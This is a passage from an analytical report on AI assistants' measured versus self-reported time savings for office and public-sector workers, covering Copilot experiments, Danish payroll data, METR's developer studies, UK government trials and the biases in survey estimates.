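effect on regular users = effect per licence ÷ share of people whom the licence turned into regular users

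The published numbers imply that this share was about 36%, since 1.3 divided by 0.36 is 3.6. The calculation assumes that a licence saved no time for anyone else. If people who used Copilot one week in three also saved some time, the formula attributes their savings to the regular users, and 3.6 hours is too high. The later estimate of two hours depends less on this assumption because it counts many more people as users.

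The average per licence is the relevant figure for a department deciding whether to buy licences for all its staff. It was 1.3 hours a week, or 3.5% of a 37-hour week. That is about 15 minutes a day, with a margin of error from 11 to 20 minutes.

### What did not change

People used Copilot most in Teams, usually to summarise calls, but the time they spent in meetings did not fall. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than about a minute a week per licence. Staff with Copilot were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, perhaps because they could read a summary afterwards.

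Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. An official can reorganise her inbox herself, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers found no significant difference for people with more such colleagues, though even in those teams only 37% had Copilot on average.

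These results seem to conflict with what British officials reported. Diarists at the business department reported that Copilot saved 0.7 hours on each set of meeting notes, even after subtractions. Both findings could be true if the saving came after the meeting, when someone would otherwise have written the minutes. The logs should then show less time in Word or on email.

Time spent in Word did not fall, and among regular Word users the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about five minutes a week. The business department's diaries imply that Copilot saved each person about 30 minutes a week on drafting documents alone. Users in the cross-government trial reported saving 24 minutes on drafting, but the companies' regular Word users spent only about 20 minutes a day in Word in total.

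Civil servants probably write more than the average employee of a telecoms or construction company, so Copilot could save them more time. People may also have used any time they saved to improve their documents. And some drafting is thinking and reading, which happens outside Word. Still, the logs don't show large savings on drafting.

Shared documents were finished 1.7 days sooner per licence. Like the case times in Brazil's control offices, this figure measures elapsed time, not hours of work.

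### What an email log counts

The researchers measured email time in sessions, which start when someone opens an email and continue until 15 minutes pass without opening another. An official who writes a report all morning and glances at a new email every ten minutes would therefore appear to spend the whole morning on email. If Copilot's summaries let her deal with the inbox once at nine and once at noon instead, her recorded email time would fall by hours, though she might have saved only a few minutes.

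Regular users dealt with email in fewer sessions and gained about four hours a week of what the study calls concentration time, defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without Outlook. Having fewer interruptions is useful, but it is not the same as saving four hours of work.

The definition makes a large difference to the estimated saving. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, measured only the time people spent reading emails, which fell by about 12 minutes a week per licence, compared with 77 minutes on the broader measure. Writing emails must account for some of the gap, and pauses between emails for some of the rest.

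The government trials differ in the same way. In the business department's diaries, writing and summarising emails saved about 13 minutes a week per diarist after subtractions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that licence holders spent 25 minutes less on email each day than their colleagues, or about two hours a week, which matches the experiment's broad measure for users. People asked how long they spend on email may well include everything they did between messages, as the logs do. So the experiment supports the DWP's finding that Copilot users spend less of their day in their inbox, but it doesn't show whether the email work itself shrank by minutes or hours.

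The logs also recorded no content, so the researchers could not tell whether emails or documents got better. They omit work done on paper, by phone or in another company's software, which makes them a poor measure for a benefits officer who works mostly in a case system.

### Would a government office see the same?

The experiment covered Copilot's first year, when companies could buy no more than 300 licences each. About 37% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week of the last two months, compared with 64% at the Department for Business and Trade a year later, in late 2024. If savings rise with use, the effect per licence would have been larger in that department.

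The companies' results could be too favourable for other reasons. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies, all of which wanted to be early adopters. The companies then picked staff who relied heavily on Office software. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't make either group typical of office workers, let alone public employees.

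Members of the comparison group could use ChatGPT, and a few obtained Copilot licences, so the experiment measures only what Copilot added to such tools.

Licence holders used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the company with the lowest use and 75% at the company with the highest. The company someone worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, while their previous work habits explained 12%. Training and management probably account for much of the difference between companies, though the researchers could not observe either. A department that bases its expected saving on another department's trial is ignoring what may be the most important influence on the result.

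### Danish workers and their payslips

Software logs record only what people do inside the software. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead examines whether AI chatbots had changed anything employers report to the tax authorities. For the study, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI to take a survey in late 2024, and received about 25,000 usable responses from 7,000 workplaces. The economists linked each response to the person's monthly pay and hours up to December 2024.

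The response rate was about 22%, which would normally raise the suspicion that mostly enthusiasts had answered. The economists randomly varied the rewards for taking part, which let them compare people who were easy to persuade with people who were not. The findings held for both groups.

Nobody assigned chatbots at random in Denmark, so the study needed another way to deal with self-selection. It compares changes instead of levels, a method known as difference-in-differences:

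D = (U₂ − U₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

U is the average pay of people who started using chatbots, and N is the average pay of similar people who did not. The 1 marks the period before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the 2 marks the period after. If pay rose by 8% in both groups, D is zero, no matter how much more users earned to begin with.

In a simple comparison, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users in the same occupation and of similar age and experience. Other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps already existed before ChatGPT. After allowing for them, the economists estimated zero effect on earnings and on recorded hours, with a margin of error that rules out an average change of more than 2%.

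An evaluator who surveyed these workers once, in 2024, could have credited chatbots with a pay rise of up to 9%. The Department for Work and Pensions similarly had a single survey and no earlier records to check its adjustment against.

The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without chatbots. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before 2022, and the economists corrected for that trend. The same method showed that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation since 2022, so it can detect effects where they exist.

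### Reported savings and recorded hours

The Danish workers did report saving time. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 70% of users said they saved time, and 15% said they saved more than an hour on the days they used one. That share was 19% where the employer encouraged use, provided its own chatbot and offered training. The 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put users' average saving at about 3% of working time.

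The Danish average of 3 per cent is 13 minutes of a 444-minute day, half the 26 minutes that British Copilot users reported. Much of the difference could come from who was asked, because the Danish average includes people who used a free chatbot only occasionally, while the British one covers mostly regular users of a paid tool. Averaged over all licences, the British figure falls to between 9 and 21 minutes, which includes the Danish result.

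Users may have saved time even though the effect on hours was zero, because payroll records show only the hours an employer pays for. An official on a 37-hour contract who finishes the minutes of a meeting early is still paid for 37 hours, and 85% of Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. A saving would appear in the records only if people went home earlier and were paid for fewer hours, or if overtime fell.

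Pay is a slightly better test, since employers may reward people who get more done. But the study could detect only quite large pay changes. If chatbots raised a worker's output by 3% and her employer passed on a third of it, her pay would rise by 1%, well inside the margin of error. The stronger evidence comes from people who reported saving more than an hour a day, which is over 13% of the working day. Their pay did not change either. Employers may have shared none of the gain, or the gain may have been smaller than these people believed, and payroll data cannot show which.

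### The public-sector part of the Danish sample

Teachers are the clearest public-service group among the 11 occupations. Office clerks, accountants, lawyers, IT support staff and human resources specialists work in both government and companies. The other five were customer support specialists, financial advisors, journalists, marketing professionals and software developers. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay in any of the 11, but the margins of error for single occupations are wide.

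Teachers reported smaller time savings than marketers or programmers. Collective agreements largely set teachers' pay, so it could not have changed much with the time any one of them saved. The same is true of civil servants on national pay scales, so pay is almost useless as a test of an AI assistant in a ministry. The result for marketers and programmers carries over better, because their employers can adjust pay freely but did not.

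Levels of use in Denmark look similar to those in government. About 60% of the Danish sample had used a chatbot at work by late 2024. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* found 68% among 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the EU in March 2025. In Danish workplaces that offered encouragement, training and their own chatbot, roughly as a government trial does, 28% of workers used a chatbot daily. At the Department for Business and Trade, 30% of licence holders were active on an average working day.

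The Danish survey also found extra work that a trial of licence holders would miss. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of users where employers had no chatbot initiative and about 17% where employers promoted them. Over a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Chatbots had also created extra work for 10% of teachers who had never used one, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

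## How self-reported savings are biased

Payroll records could not show whether Danish chatbot users had misjudged how much time they saved, but other researchers have timed people as they worked and compared the results with those people's own estimates.

A survey average can be wrong because respondents misjudge or exaggerate their own savings, or because they differ from the people who don't answer. Most of these errors inflate the estimated saving, though some of the analysts' shortcuts reduce it.

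| Source of error | Effect on the reported saving |
|---|---|
| Guessing how long the work would have taken without AI | Usually too high, sometimes too low |
| Keen staff joining the trial | Too high for the wider workforce |
| Keen users answering the survey | Too high for licence holders as a whole |
| Wanting to keep the licence | Too high |
| Politeness towards the questioner | Too high |
| Forgetting the time spent on prompts and checking | Too high |
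| Answer bands with no option for lost time | Too high |
| Counting the top band as 60 minutes | Too low |
| Counting every band at its lowest value | Too low |
| Ignoring better quality | Too low |
| Ignoring colleagues' time | Too low if colleagues gain, too high if they lose |

### Guessing the time without AI

To report a saving, a user has to compare the time a task took with an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 participants to test how well people make this comparison. The tasks were simple ones, such as a sum, that take less than five minutes without help. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take and others were timed doing them.

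| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Saving | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their unaided speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. They probably overlooked the time they would spend writing the prompt, which averaged 49 seconds, and reading the answer, which averaged 38. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower.

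Experience with the chatbot did not correct the error. Participants who had just done two tasks with it chose it for 44.5% of their next tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The first group was also more likely to think the chatbot was faster.

People may overestimate the time they save partly because they confuse ease with speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 1,237 people, in which a chatbot did not shorten the average task but reduced the effort people felt by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. An official who dislikes writing minutes may also find the task easier with AI and report that as time saved.

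These tasks were far shorter than most office work, and the time spent writing a prompt matters less when the job takes an hour. The chatbot saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and summarising a long article was one of only three tasks out of 24 where it was clearly faster.

### METR's experiment with programmers

METR tested the same kind of judgement on real work that took hours. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude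 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

| Who estimated | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, after the experiment | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (margin of error: 2% to 39% more) |

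A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it. The programmers had forecast 76 minutes, and their later estimate implies 80. A programmer who knew she had spent 119 minutes and still believed that AI had cut the time by a fifth must have thought the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI.

The programmers were reasonable judges of how long a task would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI changed those times. They also supplied the measured times, recording how long each task took when they finished it. Researchers could therefore get a usable result from self-reports by collecting times with and without AI and comparing them themselves.

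Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more on writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

### METR's results for newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the new data very weak evidence of how much.

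Many programmers in the study no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Self-selection biased the measured saving downwards, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI stayed out. In a government trial that gives licences to volunteers, self-selection biases the saving upwards.

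The first experiment may have had a little of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had kept back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also thought the tools had improved greatly since February 2025 and found it much harder to believe that AI still slowed anyone down.

METR's other work in 2026 suggests large gains for programmers, but also shows how much the question matters:

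- In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. People use AI for jobs that would have taken ages by hand but matter little, such as an interactive display of some data. Only about 2% of those METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.
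- METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 records of seven employees' work with a coding agent in January, and estimate how long an engineer would have needed without it. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treated as a soft upper limit. The employees' own estimates were lower than the model's.
- In July, Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of the company's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

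None of the three compared people's estimates with their own measured times, so they don't show whether users have become better at estimating than they were in early 2025.

### Would office workers make the same mistake?

The slowdown itself does not carry over to office work. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from experts who know a large body of code very well, and found that AI slowed people more on the tasks they knew best. The randomised experiments with Copilot and at Ireland's central bank found savings on email and on questions about a long report. An official who has written the same type of letter for years may resemble METR's programmers, but one summarising an unfamiliar report probably does not.

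People sometimes underestimate the time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers built a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster, but on average estimated their gain at about 35%. The task was short, clearly defined and the same for everyone, which is rarely true of a policy official's work.

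Doctors are a closer comparison with other public employees, because much of their paperwork is notes. Lobentanzer also reviewed studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% believed they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to have a measured reduction. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot with 79 clinicians, most of whom said they saved hours a week outside clinic time. System logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The logs covered only the 45 heaviest users, so the gap between reported and logged savings was probably wider for the whole group, though the two measures did not cover exactly the same work.

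### How accurately people report working time

Researchers who study screens and posture have been comparing workers' reports with instrument measurements since before AI assistants existed. *Validated assessment tools for screen media use*, a review, covers four studies that checked people's estimates of their computer use against monitoring software or video. Three found correlations between 0.29 and 0.51, and the fourth found 18% agreement. Even a correlation of 0.5 means the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in measured use between people.

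Average self-reports can be much more accurate than individual ones. *Calibration of Self-Reported Time Spent Sitting, Standing and Walking among Office Workers* compared 98 people's estimates of how they divided their working time with measurements from sensors they wore. Individual estimates were often far off, but the group's averages were within about two percentage points of the measurements because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

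A large survey can give a good average for time spent because random mistakes cancel out. Errors caused by a shared belief that AI is fast do not cancel out, so the British survey's 7,115 responses make its average precise but do not correct this kind of error.

### Who joins and who answers

Volunteers are more likely than other staff to expect an assistant to help them, and they may try harder to make it work. Their savings may be real, but a department that multiplies them by its whole staff will forecast too large a saving. Keen staff can also make the saving look too small when an evaluator compares them with colleagues. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) believed this happened in its trial.

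Selection happens a second time when licence holders decide whether to answer the survey. In the British cross-government trial, only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while the dashboard showed about 20% of licence holders, some 4,000 people, as inactive. The two figures are not quite comparable, because someone who stopped using it in October could be inactive in December without having "never" used it, and the Government Digital Service had usage data for only 14,500 people. Even so, inactive staff were almost certainly under-represented among respondents.

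The average saving for all licence holders depends on what the people who did not answer saved:

A = r × 26 + (1 − r) × x

A is the average saving per licence in minutes a day, r is the share who answered (7,115 out of 20,000, or 0.356), and x is the average saving of those who did not.

| Assumption about the 12,885 who did not answer | Average per licence | Share of a 444-minute day |
|---|---|---|
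| They saved as much as respondents | 26 minutes | 6% |
| Inactive staff saved nothing, and the rest as much as respondents | 21 minutes | 5% |
| Inactive staff saved nothing, and the rest half as much as respondents | 15 minutes | 3% |
| Nobody saved anything | 9 minutes | 2% |

Nine minutes is a lower bound, because it assumes that about 9,000 people who had used Copilot in the previous month gained nothing from it, which is very unlikely. The middle rows are more plausible, but the trial provides no evidence for choosing between them.

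The lowest possible average also corrects only for missing answers and assumes that respondents reported their savings accurately. If they had saved 13 minutes each instead of 26, that average would be under 5 minutes.

### Wanting to keep the licence, and politeness

Users in the Government Digital Service's trial knew they would lose Copilot, because the trial had been advertised as temporary. In the same survey that asked how much time they saved, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. Any user who expected the answers to influence whether their department renewed the licences had a reason to choose the higher of two bands of time saved.

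Survey answers suggest that the motive to keep a licence could be strong. The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considered the answers weak evidence because they varied widely and the comparison with salary relied on rough estimates of what people earn.

Some people will also overstate savings out of politeness, giving the answer they think their organisation wants when it asks whether a new tool worked. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) warns that its own results are open to this bias. About 95% of its participants reported a gain in productivity, and none of the junior staff reported no change or a loss. Staff who fear job cuts might instead understate their savings.

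People who like a tool don't always report large savings, though. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers. Of these, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was only 0.34. Many people evidently treat the two questions separately when a survey asks both.

### Forgotten checking time

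An official who thinks Copilot wrote a briefing in two minutes may not count the 15 minutes she spent correcting it, which inflates the saving she reports. Sending the briefing unread also inflates the saving, and a colleague or a minister may find a mistake later.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the second case. A worker who trusts the AI too much by a factor of m appears faster, but once the cost of missed errors is included, she loses:

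L = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

L is the loss in minutes, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is 20 minutes, a user who over-trusts the AI by a factor of 2 loses about 6 minutes, and one who over-trusts it by a factor of 4 loses about 32. Users can't report this loss because they don't know about the errors they missed.

### Answers given in bands

Asking people to choose a band of time saved makes a survey easier to answer, but the analyst then has to convert the bands into minutes. In DWP's survey, about 30% of users chose the top band of more than an hour a day, so the average saving depends heavily on how many minutes the analyst assigns to that band.

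| How the analyst counts the bands | Average saving a day |
|---|---|
| Every band at its lowest value | 28 minutes |
| Every band at its middle, and the top band as 60 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Every band at its middle, and the top band as 90 minutes | 46 minutes |

The Government Digital Service used the second method. Its cap lowers the average but also limits the effect of wild guesses, because people who overestimate their savings are likely to fall in the top band.

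DWP used the lowest value in each band for a different question, how long people with and without licences spent on eight tasks. This understates both groups' times, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. But if the bands get wider as the times rise, it understates the times more for the group that spends longer, and the gap between the groups looks too small.

Answer bands can also hide lost time. The lowest option in the cross-government survey was "none or less than 5 minutes", so people whom Copilot slowed down had no way to report it. When *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* measured both time saved and time lost, about half of users had a change close to zero, and a small group reported working longer because of AI.

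### Savings that the surveys miss

Surveys that ask only about time saved miss improvements in quality. An official may spend the same hour on a briefing and write a clearer one, but she would report no time saved. When staff at Ireland's central bank used AI to answer questions about a report, they saved time and graders also found their answers better.

Self-reported savings also leave out the effect on colleagues. If a user spends ten minutes turning a meeting transcript into a summary that saves five people ten minutes each, she would report no saving or even a loss, although the team saved 40 minutes overall. Colleagues can also lose time, for example when they have to read a long document that someone generated in seconds. The net effect across a department could be positive or negative, and it is not clear from the trials' surveys which it is.

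### A better questionnaire and a better trial

*The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) describes a company survey that avoids several of these problems. Respondents reported on the past working week, not an average day, and could enter any number of hours, including time lost. They also reported how many colleagues the work would otherwise have involved, and how much time they had spent on colleagues' material that they suspected AI had written. Only 15.8% of employees took part, so the results could still be biased by who chose to respond.

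A government questionnaire could combine these features with others:

- Ask how long a particular recent task took, including prompts and checking, and put the same question to staff without the assistant. Evaluators can then calculate the saving themselves.
- Collect the same answers before anyone receives a licence.
- Ask whether the task would have been done anyway, and how much it mattered. METR recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and giving priority to managers or productivity researchers over individual staff.
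- Take the frequency of use from software logs. Participants in the experiments by Yu and colleagues used a chatbot for 47% of tasks, while a similar group had predicted 33%.
- With staff's consent, link the logs to the survey answers, so that evaluators can see how respondents differ from everyone else. They could also follow up a random sample of people who did not reply.
- Settle the future of the licences before the survey, and tell people that their answers will not affect it.

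Even a good questionnaire depends on memory, so some of the work needs to be timed. For *Ambient scribe in general practice*, outside observers timed family doctors before and after they received an AI scribe. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the consultations were no shorter, which timing the documentation alone would not have shown.

Assigning licences by lottery would deal with self-selection into the trial, and staff who lose the draw could receive theirs a few months later. It will become harder to find people willing to work without AI, as METR discovered. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) described a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Those with the newer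 model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

A ministry whose staff all have a free chatbot could assign the paid assistant in the same way. The result would show what the ministry gets for the price of the licence, but not how much time AI saves compared with no AI.

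## Why the forecasts and the trials differ

Most errors in self-reports overstate the time saved, so correcting them would widen the gap between the trials and the forecasts. Users in the British cross-government trial reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Tony Blair Institute's forecast, a fifth of the working day, is more than three times that, and the Turing Institute's figure, 41% of working time, is seven times that. All three figures could still be roughly right, because they measure different things under different conditions.

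### One formula for both

The time an assistant saves one worker in a day is:

S = Σ (tᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ) − N

Here tᵢ is the number of minutes a day that task i would take her without the assistant, and pᵢ is the proportion of that time she saves when she uses it, after subtracting the time spent checking. As before, aᵢ is the share of occasions on which she uses it, and N is the time she spends on novel tasks.

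An exposure figure such as 41% measures only how much work AI could support. Onslow and colleagues scored 91 work activities from 0 to 1 for how well generative AI could support them. According to Werner, the scores reflected how complex each activity is, how much personal contact it needs and how much mistakes matter. Onslow and colleagues did not estimate how often staff would use AI or how much time it would save them.

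Forty-one percent of a 444-minute day is 182 minutes. If users saved 26 of those minutes and did no novel tasks, then a × p was about 14%, where a is the share of suitable work done with the assistant and p is the cut in time on that work. Many combinations of a and p give that result.

| Share of suitable work done with the assistant | Cut in time needed to save 26 minutes | The same, if novel tasks take 10 minutes a day |
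|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 20% |
| 75% | 19% | 26% |
| 50% | 29% | 40% |
| 30% | 48% | 66% |
| 20% | 71% | 99% |

If staff use the assistant for 30% of the suitable work, it has to cut the time that work takes by 48% to save 26 minutes. That is almost the 50% cut that *GPTs are GPTs* requires for a task to count as exposed. The people who scored the tasks could therefore be right about what AI can do, and a trial could still find a saving of only 26 minutes because staff used the assistant for less than a third of the suitable work.

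The Tony Blair Institute's 89 minutes fits the same formula. It is 49% of 182 minutes, about what staff would save if they used AI for all the suitable work and it halved the time. If they used AI for only 30% of that work, they would save about 27 minutes. The match is rough because the two institutes counted different tasks.

The 182-minute average also includes nurses and teachers. Staff outside frontline jobs spend a little over 200 minutes a day on activities AI could support, and for them a × p would have to be about one-eighth. Averaged over every licence in the trial, the saving was probably between 9 and 21 minutes, which makes a × p between 5% and 12%.

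### How often staff used the assistant

At the Department for Business and Trade, 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. Use peaked on 8 October 2024, early in the pilot, when half of them used it. Users took an average of 1.14 actions per working day. Even if each action had dealt with a separate half-hour piece of work, they would have done only 34 minutes of work a day with Copilot, or 19% of the 182 minutes.

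People who answered surveys used the assistant more. In the Department for Work and Pensions survey, 65% of users said they used it daily and 30% weekly, but someone who uses Copilot for one email out of 20 would also count as a daily user. In the Government Digital Service survey, 34% used it daily in Teams, 33% in Outlook and 25% in Word.

Some interviewees at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said they did not use the AI tool more because they were too busy to experiment or forgot it was there. Many preferred to rely on their own expertise for tasks they knew well. This preference matters for the forecasts because the routine tasks rated most exposed to AI are often ones an experienced official could do almost without thinking.

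Worries about data also held people back. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade had access to both M365 Copilot and the free Copilot Chat, and many confused the two when working out the rules. One interviewee said, "I was probably more hesitant to use it than I should have been". Others avoided the tool because of its environmental impact or because their manager disliked it. Most staff across the public sector did not know about the published rules. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* found that in March 2025 only 8% of its British respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, published 14 months earlier.

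Security settings also reduced the work Copilot could help with. In most of the cross-government trial, internet access was off and officials could not use Copilot to look for recent outside research, which a forecaster would count as exposed work.

### How much time each use saved

Werner lists drafting emails, preparing documents and analysing data among the tasks that the Turing Institute's researchers rated highest. The trials partly support the ratings for emails and documents but contradict the rating for data analysis, at least for 2024 tools. In observed sessions at the Department for Business and Trade, Copilot users were slower and less accurate in Excel, and staff at Ireland's central bank saved no time when they used GPT-4o to work on a dataset. DWP interviewees found that Copilot handled complex datasets and charts poorly. One of them spent much of the working day in Excel, and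 for someone like that, much of the time that the forecast counted as exposed yielded no saving.

The experiment in 66 companies gives a direct but rough measure of a × p for one task in Copilot's first year. A licence cut time on email by 11%, less than the 14% needed to save 26 minutes. Time in Word and in meetings did not fall.

Time spent checking drafts explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a briefing takes an official an hour by hand, and Copilot lets her produce a draft in 20 minutes. That saves 67% of the time, but the saving falls to 42% if she then spends 15 minutes checking the draft. She has to check every draft because she doesn't know in advance which ones contain mistakes. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diarists had noticed false information presented as fact, 43% had not, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

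For some work, checking a draft takes about as long as writing it. An interviewee who dealt with legal text at the department said it was important "that every word is right". In the cross-government trial, a participant from human resources worried about the accuracy of Copilot's output in grievance cases, where a mistake could damage the organisation's reputation. The forecasters' scores partly accounted for this, but a single score for "preparing documents" applies equally to a routine letter and a legal one.

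Some of the time saved also goes back into the same task. *Which tasks do public servants spend too long on?* (Nguyen, 2025) looked at how public employees judged the time they had recorded in the national statistics office's diaries of February 2024. They thought 41% of the time they spent on forms was excessive, but for more than 18% of the time they spent writing and reviewing reports, they said the work had needed longer. An official who already feels rushed may use the half hour Copilot saves on a first draft to improve the second, which makes the report better but does not count as a saving in the formula. This may be one reason why time in Word did not fall in the 66 companies.

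Exposure forecasts leave out novel tasks because forecasters start from lists of work that people already do. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, subtracting these tasks roughly halved the estimated saving.

### Training and short trials

The Government Digital Service left training and support to each department, and some participants said they were too busy to learn the tool properly. At the DWP, 89% of users taught themselves by experimenting and 77% used the department's own materials, but most interviewees did not remember attending a formal training session.

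Extra formal training might not have helped much. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it and more likely to recommend it. Attending the department's own sessions made no clear difference unless people had done at least five hours. Keen people probably teach themselves more, so the link doesn't prove that self-teaching works, and satisfaction doesn't measure time saved.

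Three months is a short time to change working habits, and late licences and Christmas made the cross-government trial shorter still. But a longer trial would not necessarily have produced more use. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade said they used Copilot more as the pilot went on, but weekly use among licence holders was 68% at its October peak and 67% in late November. Across government, use in Word and Outlook fell from its peak before the trial ended, though the holidays may account for some of that. Use seems to settle within weeks if a department only hands out licences. A trial this short cannot show what would happen if the department also reorganised its work around the tool.

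### What forecasters can say in their defence

The Tony Blair Institute assumed full use of tools ranging from chatbots to robots after a rollout of up to ten years. Ledingham and colleagues and Onslow and colleagues described AI's potential. Werner notes that the Turing Institute's study did not assess costs or long-term effects. The study also backed a government strategy of running pilots before scaling up. On this view, a three-month trial of one office product from 2024 does not test the forecasts.

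This defence is valid but incomplete. Use by 30% of people on a given day does not disprove a forecast that assumes full use. But for staff to save 89 minutes a day, a × p would have to rise from 14% to 49%, and the forecasters gave little evidence about how a department could achieve that. The assumption of full use also makes a ten-year forecast hard to disprove, because if the saving has not appeared by 2034, its defenders can say that the public sector never used AI fully.

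The condition also makes the forecast less useful for budgeting. A finance director deciding how many licences to buy next year needs an estimate of the time they will save at the rate her staff will actually use them.

### The press release of 2 June 2025

Critics can say that ministers presented potential savings as expected savings. Their main evidence is the UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, published on the same day as the cross-government trial's results. After reporting the trial's saving of 26 minutes a day, it cited a Turing Institute estimate as "complementing these findings". The estimate was that AI could support up to 41% of public-sector tasks, "offering significant time savings".

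The release does not explain that the 41% is time spent on certain activities and the 26 minutes is time saved, so a reader could easily conclude that the trial had achieved part of a 41% saving. It also changed the 41% figure slightly. It described the figure as a share of tasks, but the researchers had measured a share of working time, and "up to" is misleading because 41% was their average. One of the bullet points at the top gave another version, that AI can help with half of office work.

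The release's examples more openly treated exposure to AI as time saved. According to the release, teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning, and AI could support up to 75% of it, "freeing more time for the classroom". That support would free about 75 minutes only if teachers did none of the supported work themselves.

The release went further on civil servants' email, claiming that AI could cut the roughly 30 minutes they spend on it each day by over 70%. That would save at least 21 minutes a day, four-fifths of what trial users reported saving on all their work. The Department for Business and Trade's diaries showed a saving on email of under three minutes a day, and a licence cut email time by only 11% in the 66 companies. Only the DWP's comparison of users with colleagues found a saving of similar size, and its task estimates add up to more than is credible.

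The release also made a generous estimate from the 26 minutes. It put the total saving at the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back, which is right only if all 20,000 licence holders saved 26 minutes every working day. The release's notes described the 26 minutes as an average "across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", but the Government Digital Service had 7,115 survey answers. The total falls to about 900 people if inactive licence holders saved nothing, and to about 400 if only the respondents saved time.

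In the government's favour, the release said "could" in most places, and its notes stated that the savings were self-reported. The Government Digital Service's report also told readers to consider such figures alongside other research. The main fault was setting the trial result and the 41% side by side without explaining how they differ, and news coverage repeated it. For example, Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work* reported the two together and described the 41% as a share of tasks.

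Ministers still announce savings in advance. In June 2026, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said an AI rollout would save "thousands of days" of staff time at the Ministry of Justice (*Lammy*, Civil Service World, 2026).

### Would better tools close the gap?

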